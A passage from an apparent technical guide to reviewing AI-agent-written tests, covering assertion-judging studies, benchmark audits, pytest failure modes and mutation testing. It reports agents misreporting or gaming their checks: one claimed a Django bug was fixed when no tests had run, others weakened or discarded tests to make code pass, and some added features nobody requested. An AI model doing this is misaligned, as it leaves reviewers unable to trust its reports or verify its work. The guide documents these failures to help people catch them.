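The assertions were postconditions, which should hold for every valid input, whereas each test in the shipping example checks only one input. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would reject at least one correct result. T3 has the same defect because it rejects the correct total of $50.

The 26 functions came from HumanEval, a collection of short programming exercises. Each had one correct and one incorrect assertion, which GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, some added a condition, some left one out, and some did both. Other items had no comment.

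| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Share judged correctly | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when judged correctly | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when misjudged | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

Participants rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions, about the rate expected from random guessing. They rejected only 26% of the correct ones, so their answers were still somewhat informative. Their average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly, so confidence did not help identify mistakes. Participants who caught an incorrect assertion spent about 26 seconds longer on it than those who accepted one.

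The largest gap came from a function called `common`, which returns the values that two lists share, in order and without repeats. This was the incorrect assertion, where `ret` is the function's result:

```
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

This assertion is incorrect, though it seems to follow the description closely. It takes the values found in both lists, sorts them and appears to require that each occurs once. But it counts occurrences in the function's result, where every value already occurs once, so it never removes repeats from the first list. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], a correct function returns [1], but the expression on the right gives [1, 1], so the assertion fails. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

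Results for single functions are rough, because each assertion received only about 14 judgements on average. They also varied widely. For `match_parens`, 82% recognised the incorrect assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. A reviewer's chance of catching a mistake in a particular assertion may therefore be far from 49%.

### Explanations, experience and judging strength

The researchers had preregistered a prediction that comments would help. Comments made no significant difference to accuracy overall, even when they described the assertion exactly, but participants took longer when they had a comment to read.

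Participants who read comments that left out a condition were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had no comment, and were more confident (4.25 against 3.99). The loss of accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with exact comments, and the researchers made no general correction for running many statistical tests, so the result needs confirmation. The effect is plausible, though. If an agent describes a test of the shipping function as "checks that large orders ship free", the reader may stop thinking about where "large" begins.

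Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted how accurately participants judged assertions. The form of the assertion mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, participants had about twice the odds of judging an assertion correctly if it contained an arithmetic equality or a type check. They tended to do worse on assertions with "if this, then that" conditions, though that result was borderline.

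Participants could somewhat tell strong assertions from weak ones. For correct assertions, their completeness ratings correlated weakly (0.18) with a separate measure of how many bugs the assertion could detect. The researchers take this as a sign of intuitive understanding, but the correlation is too weak to rely on when deciding whether a particular test is strong enough.

### How people reached their answers

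In a follow-up study, ten more people judged five assertions each while describing their reasoning aloud. Seven were professional programmers. The researchers chose three functions where the first experiment had shown a large gap between correct and incorrect assertions and two where it had shown a small one. They identified five strategies, which participants often combined:

- **Comparing clauses:** checking each condition in the assertion against the description or the function.
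- **Walking through the logic:** following the data through the assertion step by step.
- **Positive examples:** finding an input and a correct result that the assertion accepts.
- **Negative examples:** finding an input and a correct result that the assertion rejects.
- **Intuition:** deciding that it looks right or wrong without a systematic check.

Comparing the description with the assertion clause by clause works well when the assertion omits a condition. One participant noticed at once that an assertion was missing the requirement that all the numbers be integers. The comparison helps less with `common`, where every condition in the description seems to have a counterpart in the assertion.

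A negative example would settle whether an assertion is correct, but participants mostly used one once they were already suspicious. They judged assertions incorrect in 29 of the 50 responses and used a negative example in 18 of those, 14 times to confirm a suspicion they had formed in another way. They only occasionally tried to break an assertion that seemed right, and an assertion like the one for `common` gives little reason for suspicion.

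Participants used intuition in 12 responses and got seven of those wrong, compared with four of the other 38. They may have used intuition when the question was hard, so it may not have caused the errors. With ten people and five functions, these sessions can suggest how mistakes happen but can't show which strategy works best.

### How far the result applies to a reviewer

Some features of the experiment made the task easier than an ordinary review. The functions were short, each had a written description, and participants could assume that the code was correct. A reviewer of an agent's work has to consider that the code, the test or both may be wrong.

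The assertions came from models released in 2023, and current agents probably write fewer incorrect ones. Kaufman and Murali expect the result to hold for newer models because it concerns human understanding, but the mistakes these models still make could be easier or harder to see.

The comparison between correct and incorrect assertions was also exploratory. The researchers designed the experiment to study comments and noticed this larger effect during early analysis. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but a study designed to measure it would give a more trustworthy figure.

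An older experiment, reported in *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (Honfi, 2017), used tests more like T3. In it, 54 graduate students judged tests that a conventional tool had generated by recording the code's output. The median misclassification rate was 33% for tests that had recorded faulty output and 25% for correct tests. These participants caught more of the bad tests than Kaufman and Murali's did.

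### What a reviewer would accept and reject

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 assertions and 200 of them are wrong. A reviewer with the accuracies from the 2026 experiment would sort them like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 591 | 209 | 800 |
| Wrong | 102 | 98 | 200 |
| Total | 693 | 307 | 1,000 |

Of the 693 accepted assertions, 102 are wrong, so reading them reduced the share of wrong assertions only from 20% to about 15%. Of the 307 rejected assertions, 209, or about two thirds, are right. An agent that tried to fix every rejected assertion would damage about two good ones for each bad one it repaired.

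The 20% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Wrong before review | Wrong among those accepted | Right among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 91% |
| 20% | 15% | 68% |
| 50% | 41% | 35% |

The true rate varies with the model and the task, and it was far above 20% for the older models that Yu and colleagues tested. As agents improve and the rate falls, a larger share of the reviewer's objections will be mistaken, unless reviewers improve too.

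Adding a second reader helps, but it also means rejecting more correct assertions. If two reviewers with these accuracies judged independently and the team kept only the assertions both accepted, about 11% of those kept would be wrong, and the team would have rejected 45% of the correct ones. This is optimistic, because reviewers' mistakes aren't independent. Nine in ten participants missed the same error in `common`.

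### Five engineers per task

OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro shows how experts judge tests when they have more help. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark that takes its tasks from the history of software projects. An agent writes code from a description of a change, and the benchmark runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. The audit shows how consistently people and agents recognise faulty tests, but it doesn't measure how often AI-written tests are faulty, because these tests came from human projects.

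OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could access the project and run its tests then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review marked 200 tasks as broken, 27.4% of the benchmark.

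Separately, five experienced software engineers examined each of the 286 tasks. They had the task description, the tests and a reference solution, and they formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They marked 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the whole benchmark.

The two reviews also differed on what was wrong. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases for the kinds of problem the agents had flagged. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the two sides agreed in 74% of cases, which could suggest agreement on whether a task was broken, but OpenAI's figure covers only the type of problem.

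The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Tests that are too strict can leave clearer evidence. In one example from The Decoder, the description asked for a single space but the hidden test required two, so a solution that followed the instructions failed. A weak test lets an incomplete solution pass, so there is no failure to investigate.

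Agreement between the groups doesn't show that either was right. Neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter did not select, so the audit can't show how many problems everyone missed. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one person who audited the whole set reports that 15% to 24% of its tasks are unsolvable because the task is ambiguous or the tests are too narrow. That figure excludes tasks whose only flaw is that the tests are too weak, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

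### Trying to break each assertion

These results suggest that a reviewer should try to break an important assertion, even one that looks right, by looking for a wrong result that it accepts and a correct result that it rejects. The first search exposes weak tests such as T4. The second exposes T3, and would have exposed the assertion for `common` as soon as someone tried a list with a repeated value. Repeated values, empty lists, and values on and beside a boundary are good inputs to try first. Kaufman and Murali didn't test whether this habit improves accuracy, but one valid counterexample is enough to show that an assertion is flawed, however confident the reviewer was in it.

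When an assertion is too complicated to check this way, the reviewer can ask the agent to replace it with a few concrete cases:

```
assert common([1, 1, 2], [1, 4]) == [1]
assert common([3, 2], [2, 3]) == [2, 3]
assert common([1], [2]) == []
```

These cover fewer inputs than a general rule, but the reviewer can check each expected value against the description without working through any logic.

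A reviewer should cover the agent's comment, decide what the assertion requires, and then compare that reading with the comment. The engineers in OpenAI's audit likewise formed their own opinions before reading anyone else's. If the assertion includes a condition that the comment leaves out, the reviewer should check that condition against the requirement. A second agent can also look for suspicious assertions, as long as the reviewer checks each one it lists before treating it as a fault.

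The reviewer's own objections need the same care, since many of them will be mistaken. Before asking for a change, the reviewer should find the sentence in the requirement that the assertion contradicts, or write down a correct result that would fail the assertion. If the reviewer can do neither, they should send the objection to the product owner as a question and leave the test unchanged until the owner answers.

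## Seeing each test fail

A reviewer can usually check a test by running it against a wrong result, rather than only imagining one that its assertion would accept. Until someone has seen the test fail, a pass doesn't show that it can fail. Its assertion may be unable to fail, or the test may not be running.

Mark Seemann, a software developer who writes about testing, argued on his ploeh blog in January 2026 that a developer who writes a new test is predicting, usually without saying so, that it will fail while the feature is missing. Seeing it fail doesn't prove the test correct, he said, but it gives a reason to trust it. A developer who asks a model to write tests for finished code doesn't see them fail first.

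### Three ways to get a failure

The earliest time to see a test fail is before the feature exists. Someone writes the test and runs it, then lets the agent write the code. The extra run takes little effort, but the team has to plan for it, because the chance is gone once an agent delivers code and tests together. If the function doesn't exist yet, any test of it will stop with an import error before checking anything. A placeholder that returns a fixed value, such as 0, lets the test reach its assertion.

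For a bug fix, the version before the fix already contains the fault. The reviewer keeps the new tests, puts the old product code back and runs them. If `main` still holds the old version and the agent's work is committed, three commands are enough:

```
git restore --source=main -- shop/pricing.py
pytest tests/test_pricing.py
git restore -- shop/pricing.py
```

This costs one more run, or more if the old version needs different libraries or lacks a function that the tests import.

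The third way is to break the relevant line by hand, run the test and restore the line. It works whenever the code runs and is often the only choice for tests of behaviour that nobody has changed. Seemann recommends it for tests that a model wrote after the code. Someone has to choose faults that matter and repeat these steps for each one. Afterwards, `git diff` should show no leftover change. Mutation testing automates this process.

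Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, ran the old-version check on 30 merged pull requests in which agents claimed to have made software faster and had also changed tests. The tests could run on the old code in 28 of the pull requests, and they passed in 17 of those. Some of these passes are legitimate, since a test that guards against changed results should pass before and after a speed-up. But nine of the 30 pull requests had tests that asserted something about performance, and the tests failed on the old code for a performance reason in only two of the 30. One test that Qi and colleagues re-ran required a function to process 100 paths within 100 milliseconds. The old version took about 41 microseconds, so the test would fail only if the function became more than 2,000 times slower.

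### Breaking the shipping function

Here is what the agent's four tests do after each of four small changes to the shipping code. The last change corrects the code.

| Change | T1 (expects 100) | T2 (expects 23) | T3 (expects 55) | T4 (expects more than 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' discount from 10% to 20% | passes | fails, gets 21 | passes | passes |
| Shipping fee from $5 to $6 | passes | fails, gets 24 | fails, gets 56 | passes |
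| Free-shipping limit from $50 to $500 | fails, gets 105 | passes | passes | passes |
| ">" to ">=" | passes | passes | fails, gets 50 | passes |

A test should fail for at least one plausible mistake in the behaviour it claims to check. T2 covers a member who pays for shipping, and it fails when either the discount or the fee is wrong. T4 passes throughout, and no plausible mistake in the discount, the limit or the fee makes it fail. It would fail if the function returned only the shipping charge, which is zero for this order, but so would T1 and T2.

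T3 fails when the fee changes, even though its expected value is wrong. A failure shows that the test's result depends on the code, but not that its expected value is correct.

A placeholder that returned 0 would have made all four tests fail, including T4. Failing before the feature exists therefore shows only that a test can distinguish the feature from its absence. Seeing the test fail on a planted fault close to the real behaviour is a better check.

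### Reading the failure

Suppose the reviewer corrects T3 to expect 50 and runs it on the faulty code. pytest, a widely used test runner for Python, prints:

```
>       assert total(50, member=False) == 50
E       assert 55 == 50
E        +  where 55 = total(50, member=False)
```

This is the right failure. It comes from the intended assertion, and 55 is the total the bug should produce. It helps to predict that number before running the test, because a different total would mean something else is wrong.

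When a test fails with an import error, the reviewer learns nothing about the assertion, because it never ran. The same is true of a missing fixture (set-up code that runs before a test, for example to create a database) and of most timeouts. pytest separates some of these cases by printing "ERROR" for a problem during loading or set-up and "FAILED" for a problem in the test itself. But a misspelt variable inside the test also produces "FAILED", so the reviewer has to read the message as well as the label.

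*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule when training a model to write tests. A test gets credit for detecting a faulty version only if an assertion fails; an uncaught error does not count. A reviewer needs one exception, for when the reported bug is a crash, because that crash is then the failure to look for.

### Tests that never ran

A test that never ran can't fail, and the run may still look successful. When a run ends, the runner returns an exit code, a number that tells other programs how it went. Zero means success, and the service that runs a team's tests automatically often looks at nothing else. pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven codes, including 1 for failed tests and 5 for a run that found no tests. These are the common ways for a test not to run:

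| What happened | What pytest prints | Exit code |
|---|---|---|
| The file's or function's name doesn't fit the naming pattern | a "collected" count that is too low | 0, or 5 if it found no tests |
| Two tests in one file share a name, so the later one replaces the earlier | a count that is one too low | 0 |
| A marker told pytest to skip the test | "1 skipped" | 0 |
| A filter on the command line left it out | "1 deselected" | 0, or 5 if no tests remain |
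| pytest couldn't import the test file | "error during collection" | 2 |
| The set-up crashed before the test body | "1 error", not "1 failed" | 1 |

The codes apply only if nothing else in the run went wrong. The *Exit codes* documentation for rstest, a runner that uses the same codes, confirms that collection errors abort a run with code 2 in both programs.

Pytest can exit with code 0 despite any of the first four problems, so the reviewer should also compare test counts. If the agent added six tests, the number collected should rise by six, and the numbers skipped and deselected should stay the same.

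A script can also discard the exit code. `pytest || true` returns a success code even when tests fail. `pytest | tee log.txt`, which saves the output to a file, normally returns the exit code of `tee` rather than that of `pytest`. In both cases the failures are still in the log, but the automatic check passes.

An agent's edit can stop the test runner before any test starts. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to Django, a Python web framework, in which the agent used a name it hadn't imported. The test runner calls the edited function at start-up, so neither of the two requested test suites ran. The agent still reported the bug as fixed. In another case, an agent working on pytest itself deleted a return value that pytest needs at start-up. When Gao restored it, the tests ran, and the one for the requested fix failed, so the original bug was still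 there.

Gao records such runs as "unknown" rather than "fail", and reviewers can do the same with hand-planted faults. A fault that crashes the program at start-up makes every test fail, including T4, so it gives no information about any of them. A run can also appear to pass without testing anything. When Gao simulated a missing copy of npm, which one helper script used to start JavaScript tests, the script could report "all tests clean" without having run a single test body.

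### How often agents' tests fail before a fix and pass after it

Researchers call a test fail-to-pass if it fails on the code before a fix and passes afterwards. If the fix is correct, this is the same as a fault-revealing test. Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SWT-Bench*, gave agents 340 real issues from projects in eight programming languages and asked for tests that reproduce them. The agents had the issue and the old code, but not the fix. These are the results for the two most capable models, as shares of the 340 issues:

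| | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | Codex with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| At least one test fails on the old code | 89.1% | 84.1% |
| At least one test fails before the fix and passes after it | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| The same, and no test fails after the fix | 65.3% | 56.5% |

The drop from the first row to the second comes from tests that failed for the wrong reason. For an issue in the search tool ripgrep, the agent wrote a test that expected line numbers in the output but didn't turn on the option that prints them. The test failed on both the old code and the repaired code. Before a fix exists, an agent can check that its test fails on the old code, but not that it passes on the repaired code.

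Results also depend on the programming language. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 82.5% of the Python issues and 52.5% of the C++ ones, so studies that use only Python probably overstate how well models perform.

An agent can also spoil a good test by editing it later in the session. An agent working on Express, a JavaScript web framework, wrote a test that reproduced the bug, then revised it to satisfy the project's style rules. The revised test no longer exercised the reported behaviour. A failure therefore counts as evidence only if it comes from the final version of the test.

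Kusama and colleagues checked the tests against the fix that the projects' developers had written. A reviewer has only the agent's fix, which may contain the same mistake as the test. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), GPT-5-mini wrote a fix and a test in the same session for each of 433 issues. It got 166 fixes wrong, and 52% of those came with a test that wasn't fail-to-pass, compared with 13% of the correct fixes. Shared misreadings don't explain all of this overlap, because hard issues would produce some of it even if the model wrote the fix and test separately. Whatever the cause, a reviewer is more likely to get a bad test when the fix is wrong.

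The before-and-after check is still useful to agents. Mohsin and colleagues ran each test their agent wrote on the repository with the fix and again with the fix removed, and gave no credit to tests that passed both times. Using this procedure and an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the agent solved 52.8% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A control that made eight attempts per task solved 46.8% and took about twice as many steps. The procedure also sent the agent to different places in the code and ran the project's existing tests, so the before-and-after check may account for only part of the gain.

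### Test-first work and the loop nobody watches

In test-driven development, a developer writes a failing test ("red"), writes enough code to make it pass ("green"), and tidies the code. This order suits work with agents, since the models in Konstantinou and colleagues' 2026 experiment caught more faults when they wrote the tests before the code. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) reports that fail-to-pass tests gave repair agents a clear signal of failure, which kept them from settling on plausible but wrong patches.

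Simply telling an agent to work this way has had mixed results. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) collects several comparisons. One set of test-driven instructions raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 21.4% to 28.6% on 14 tasks, a difference of one task, and used 78% more tokens. Another lowered it from 80% to 70% on ten tasks, also a difference of one. In a comparison with 100 tasks, instructions to use test-driven development left Qwen3-Coder-30B's success rate at 31%, while the share of existing tests that its changes broke rose from 6.1% to 9.9%. When the agent was also told which tests its change could affect, that share fell to 1.8%, though the success rate was 29%. This information may have mattered more than the instructions to use test-driven development. Liang and colleagues also point out that instructing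 an agent to write the test first doesn't show that it saw a relevant failure.

Seemann objects that an agent can alternate between red and green so fast that a developer notices only the colours changing. He calls the result "ex-post tests with extra ceremony", meaning that the developer knows no more than if the agent had written the tests after the code.

Evidence from inside such loops supports him. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests first, then revises both tests and code as it runs them. In fewer than 10% of its failures, the agent spoiled good code to satisfy a bad test or discarded a good test to save bad code. In most of the others, the code passed all the agent's tests but failed held-out tests that the agent couldn't see. The tests and the code had become consistent with each other while both missed part of the requirement.

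A passing final test run is weak evidence in ordinary agent sessions too. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features to a program in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new feature, compared with 45.2% of stages that ended with a failing test. When the previous stage had gone wrong, 24.5% of the stages that ended with the agent's tests passing also passed the hidden tests.

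Seemann does describe a version of the loop that he considers sound. Adapted slightly, it leaves a person with these steps:

1. Read the test and compare it with the requirement before the agent writes any code.
2. See the test fail, and check that the message comes from the intended assertion.
3. Commit the test on its own, then ask the agent to make it pass.
4. Compare the test file with that commit. If the agent changed the test, go back to the first step.
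5. See the unchanged test pass, and read the new code.

Nobody has to watch the agent's edits between the third and fourth steps. Nobody has to watch the failing run either, if an automatic service ran the committed test and kept the output. The fourth step is the easiest to forget. A passing result doesn't show whether an edit made the test more accurate or merely weaker. Seemann also suggests having people write the tests and the model write the code, though he doubts that many developers would want to work this way.

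### When a wrong repair passes too

A test can fail before a fix, pass after it, fail from the intended assertion, and still accept a wrong repair. Gao found an example in Django. Commands in Django print through a wrapper object. Programs often hold text back for a moment before sending it on, and `flush()` is supposed to send it immediately. The bug was that calling `flush()` on the wrapper did nothing to the real output underneath. In shortened form, the project's official test does this:

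```
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
stdout.write('OK')
assert underlying_flush.called
```

`underlying_flush` is a mock that records whether anything called the real output's `flush()`. The original code never calls that method, so the test fails, as it should.

Gao had two open models repair the bug. Devstral Small 2 correctly gave the wrapper a `flush()` that passes the call on. Qwen3-Coder-30B instead made every `write()` flush the output and did not fix the wrapper's own `flush()`. The official test passes on both repairs. It passes on Qwen's because the first line triggers the mock before the test reaches the call it is supposed to check.

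To tell the repairs apart, the test has to clear the mock's record after the write and check it immediately after the explicit flush:

```
stdout.write('Working...')
underlying_flush.reset_mock()
stdout.flush()
assert underlying_flush.called
```

The second write has to go, or at least move below the assertion. Otherwise it would trigger the mock again and hide the fault despite the reset. Gao also tried both repairs with an output object that can write but has no `flush()`, which the original code supported:

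| | Official test | Test with the reset | Output without `flush()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | fails | fails | works |
| Devstral's repair | passes | passes | works |
| Qwen's repair | passes | fails | crashes |

If you delete `stdout.flush()` from the official test to see whether that line matters, the test still passes on both repairs, so the deletion doesn't distinguish them. With Devstral's repair, this seems to be because Python flushes the wrapper when it discards it at the end of the command, and the mock records that call as well.

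Qwen produced the same patch in both of its runs on this issue, and the patch passed every additional official test that Gao selected. One bug and one wrong patch can't show how often this happens, but the weakness is easy to look for. When an assertion checks only whether something happened, the reviewer should look for anything else in the test that could have caused it, then clear the record just before the action and assert just after it.

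## Running mutation testing and reading its results

Planting a few faults in the shipping code by hand takes minutes, but doing it for every line of a large change is impractical. Mutation testing tools automate this by making many mutants, which are copies of the code with a small fault added, and running the tests on each one. They then list the mutants that didn't make any test fail, which points to behaviour the suite doesn't check. However, the tool treats the current code as correct, so it can't show whether the tests' expected values are right.

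### The procedure

Common tools are PIT for Java, StrykerJS for JavaScript and TypeScript, and mutmut for Python. They differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps:

1. Run the whole suite on the unchanged code. Every test has to pass, because the tool will later treat any failure as a reaction to a mutant.
2. Record which tests execute which lines.
3. Generate the mutants.
4. For each mutant, run the tests that reach the changed line.
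5. Classify the mutant by what happened.
6. Compute the score and list the survivors for someone to examine.

The fifth step has five possible results:

| Result | What happened | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | at least one test failed | counts for the suite |
| Timed out | the program ran far longer than usual, often in an endless loop | usually counts as killed |
| Survived | tests ran the changed line and all passed | counts against the suite |
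| Not covered | no test ran the changed line | counts against the suite |
| Error | the mutant didn't compile, or the tool itself failed | left out |

The mutation score is the number of mutants killed (including timeouts) divided by the total number killed, surviving and not covered, excluding mutants known to be equivalent to the original. Suppose a tool makes 100 usable mutants, of which 70 are killed, 2 time out, 18 survive and 10 are not covered. The score is 72%. Some reports leave out the uncovered mutants, which raises the score to 72 out of 90, or 80%, so a reviewer should check which score an agent is quoting.

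### What the tools change

A mutation operator is a rule for making a small change. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's mutation system, which used the first five kinds of operator in this table. Many tools also change constants.

| Operator | Typical change | In the shipping code |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | `a + b` to `a - b` | `goods + shipping` to `goods - shipping` |
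| Comparison | `a > b` to `a >= b` | `goods > 50` to `goods >= 50` |
| Logical connector | `a and b` to `a or b` | none |
| Unary operator | `b` to `not b` | `member` to `not member` |
| Statement removal | delete a statement | none used here |
| Constant | 5 to 6 | the $5 fee becomes $6 |

Petrović and colleagues use an example to show how deleting a statement can expose a gap in tests. A function creates an empty buffer, appends some content and returns the buffer. Its tests run every line, so coverage is complete, but they never check the content. They still pass when the tool deletes the line that appends it.

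### Eight mutants of the shipping code

Here are eight mutants of the faulty shipping function, with the result of each of the agent's four tests:

| Change | T1 (expects 100) | T2 (expects 23) | T3 (expects 55) | T4 (expects more than 0) | Mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.9 | passes | fails, gets 43 | passes | passes | killed |
| ">" to ">=" | passes | passes | fails, gets 50 | passes | killed |
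| ">" to "<" | fails, gets 105 | fails, gets 18 | passes | passes | killed |
| 0 to 1 | fails, gets 101 | passes | passes | passes | killed |
| 5 to 6 | passes | fails, gets 24 | fails, gets 56 | passes | killed |
| plus to minus | passes | fails, gets 13 | fails, gets 45 | passes | killed |
| `member` to `not member` | fails, gets 90 | fails, gets 25 | fails, gets 50 | passes | killed |
| 50 to 51 | passes | passes | passes | passes | survives |

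The suite kills seven of the eight mutants, a score of 87.5%. T4 kills none of them, but the score doesn't show this because the other tests kill all seven. If T4 asserted the correct total of 54, it would kill four mutants and the score would still be 87.5%. To find a test like T4, the reviewer needs a table of which tests kill which mutants. Tools often stop at the first failing test for each mutant to save time, so the reviewer may need to change a setting to get the full table.

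The score also depends on which mutation operators the tool uses. Four of these mutants change a constant, and a tool that made only the other four would give the same suite a score of 100%. Scores are comparable only when they come from the same tool, with the same settings, mutating the same code.

The second row is the most misleading. The mutant with ">=" is the correct program, and T3 kills it because T3 expects the wrong total. Deleting T3 would make the suite better but lower its score to 75%, since no other test kills that mutant. Correcting T3 to expect 50 would make it fail on the current code, so the tool would refuse to start or the reviewer would have to leave T3 out. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) does not apply mutation testing to code that may already be buggy, because requiring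 all tests to pass excludes the tests that expose the bug.

Once someone corrects the code to ">=" and T3 to 50, the four tests kill all eight mutants. The two comparison mutants now change ">=" to ">" and to "<". T3 kills the mutant that survived before, because raising the limit to $51 would add shipping to a $50 order. T4 still kills nothing, so a suite can score 100% and still contain a useless test.

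### Deciding what to do about a survivor

The reviewer starts by looking for an input on which the original and the mutant give different results. For the change from 50 to 51 in the faulty code, a non-member's order of $51 is one. The original ships it free and returns 51, while the mutant returns 56. The next thing to check is which result the requirement supports. Shipping is free from $50, so 51 is right and the suite needs this test:

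```
assert total(51, member=False) == 51
```

The test passes on the current code and kills the mutant. It doesn't expose the bug at exactly $50. But a reviewer who has just looked up where free shipping starts has good reason to check that price too, and will then see that T3 contradicts the rule.

This survivor needed a new input, because the original and the mutant give the same result for all four existing inputs. Other survivors need only a stronger assertion. *MuMuTestUp* (2026), a system in which language models update old tests, labels the mutants on each line for the model. It treats uncovered mutants as a sign that the tests must reach more code, and survivors as a sign that the assertions are too weak. Weak assertions are a sensible first guess for a survivor, but the shipping example shows that a line can have strong assertions and still lack an input for which the mutant and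 the original give different results.

Sometimes a surviving mutant meets the requirement and the original program doesn't. Without T3, the ">=" mutant would survive, and the right response would be to correct the program. A reviewer who assumes every surviving mutant is a faulty version of a correct program would miss the bug.

In other cases there is no input to find. An equivalent mutant behaves like the original on every input, so no valid test can kill it. Take the function that returns the larger of two numbers:

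```
return a if a > b else b
```

When a function compares two numbers and returns one of them, changing ">" to ">=" affects only the case where the numbers are equal, and then both versions return the same number. The reviewer should mark this mutant as equivalent, note the reason and leave it out of the score. A single input that gives different results in the two versions would prove the label wrong. Proving equivalence is harder, and no program can decide it in every case, so some labels will remain judgements.

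A mutant can also make a real change that nobody needs to test. Petrović and colleagues give the example of a mutant that creates a Java list with room for 16 items instead of 64. The list grows when needed, so users see no difference. A test could measure the memory reserved, but it would fail whenever a developer tuned the number. Changes to debugging messages usually don't need tests either. If a surviving mutant is in a feature that no requirement covers, the reviewer should ask whether the product needs the feature. Agents sometimes add options that nobody requested, and deleting one also removes the need to test it.

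### Faults taken from the requirement

None of the eight mutants breaks the rule that the shop applies the $50 limit after the discount. This version of the corrected code does, because its second line compares the list price with the limit:

```
goods = price * 0.9 if member else price
shipping = 0 if price >= 50 else 5
return goods + shipping
```

The four tests still get 100, 23, 50 and 54, so they all pass, including the corrected T3. The same fault also survives the original suite on the original code. To expose it, a test needs a member's order that costs at least $50 before the discount and less than $50 after it:

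```
assert total(52, member=True) == pytest.approx(51.80)
```

The correct program reduces the price of the goods to $46.80 and adds $5, while the faulty one charges only $46.80. The test uses `approx` because Python's arithmetic gives 51.800000000000004 here, so an exact comparison with 51.80 would fail even for the correct program. The reviewer's own list of expected results included a similar case, a member's order of $55.

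The operators in the table above change a symbol, a constant or a statement regardless of the code's purpose. None of them replaces `goods` with `price`, but someone reading the rule could write that mutant by imagining that a programmer overlooked "then" in "If the goods then cost $50 or more". A language model can do the same for each sentence of a specification. The resulting mutants may differ from the original code in several places, but each breaks one requirement.

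In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) used this method to build a benchmark from 165 open-source command-line programs. For each section of a program's specification, they chose up to six reference tests and had a coding agent make a chosen test fail by changing the program to violate a requirement. They kept the three most promising mutants per section and had an agent narrow those that disturbed unrelated behaviour. They then dropped any mutant that the chosen test no longer killed or that more than 20% of the unrelated tests killed. Narrowing and filtering raised the share of mutants killed by only the chosen test from 32% to 73%.

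Two of their surviving mutants show different gaps. In the code-search tool ast-grep, one mutant made a command that should accept several files ignore the second one. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite missed the fault because it tested the command with only one file, so it needs a test with more than one. Another mutant produced a command-completion script for the Zsh shell when the user asked for one for the Elvish shell. Claude Opus 5's suite requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the Zsh script passed. That test needs a better assertion.

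When Egashira and colleagues asked an agent for narrow mutants without telling it to change the underlying logic, it sometimes copied values from the target test. One such mutant misbehaved only when the user entered three particular domain names from that test. With the instruction, the agent wrote a mutant that dropped all but the first of any three domains. A reviewer who asks a model for mutants should give the same instruction and discard any that misbehave only on one odd value.

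The blog post *Improving AI-generated tests using mutation testing* describes a version that one person can run without a special tool. Its author had an AI-written web application with 98% test coverage. In a new session, he asked a model to read the code but not the tests, and to plan realistic bugs and where to introduce them. He checked the session's record to confirm that the model hadn't opened a test file. After he cleared the context, the model introduced the bugs and reported that the suite had caught 30 of 40. The result comes from one small application and relies on the model's own count, and the post doesn't say whether anyone checked the ten survivors for equivalence.

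The tests were hidden so that the model wouldn't just alter whatever they already checked. Hiding them makes sense when the reviewer wants to estimate how much the suite catches. A reviewer who only wants to find more gaps can show the model the tests and ask for faults they miss, but the share caught is then a poor measure of the suite, because the model chose the faults after seeing the tests.

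### Run time, flaky tests and changed lines

Before testing mutants, the tool records which tests reach which lines, so it can run only the tests that reach each mutated line. Running a two-minute suite in full on 600 mutants would take 20 hours. If the average mutant needs only a twentieth of the suite's running time, the total falls to one hour, and several machines can share the work.

Mutating only the lines that a pull request changes reduces the work the most and keeps the list of surviving mutants short enough for a reviewer to read. However, an agent may have weakened or deleted a test for code it didn't change, and a run limited to changed lines won't detect this. The reviewer should also mutate the code that any edited or deleted test used to check.

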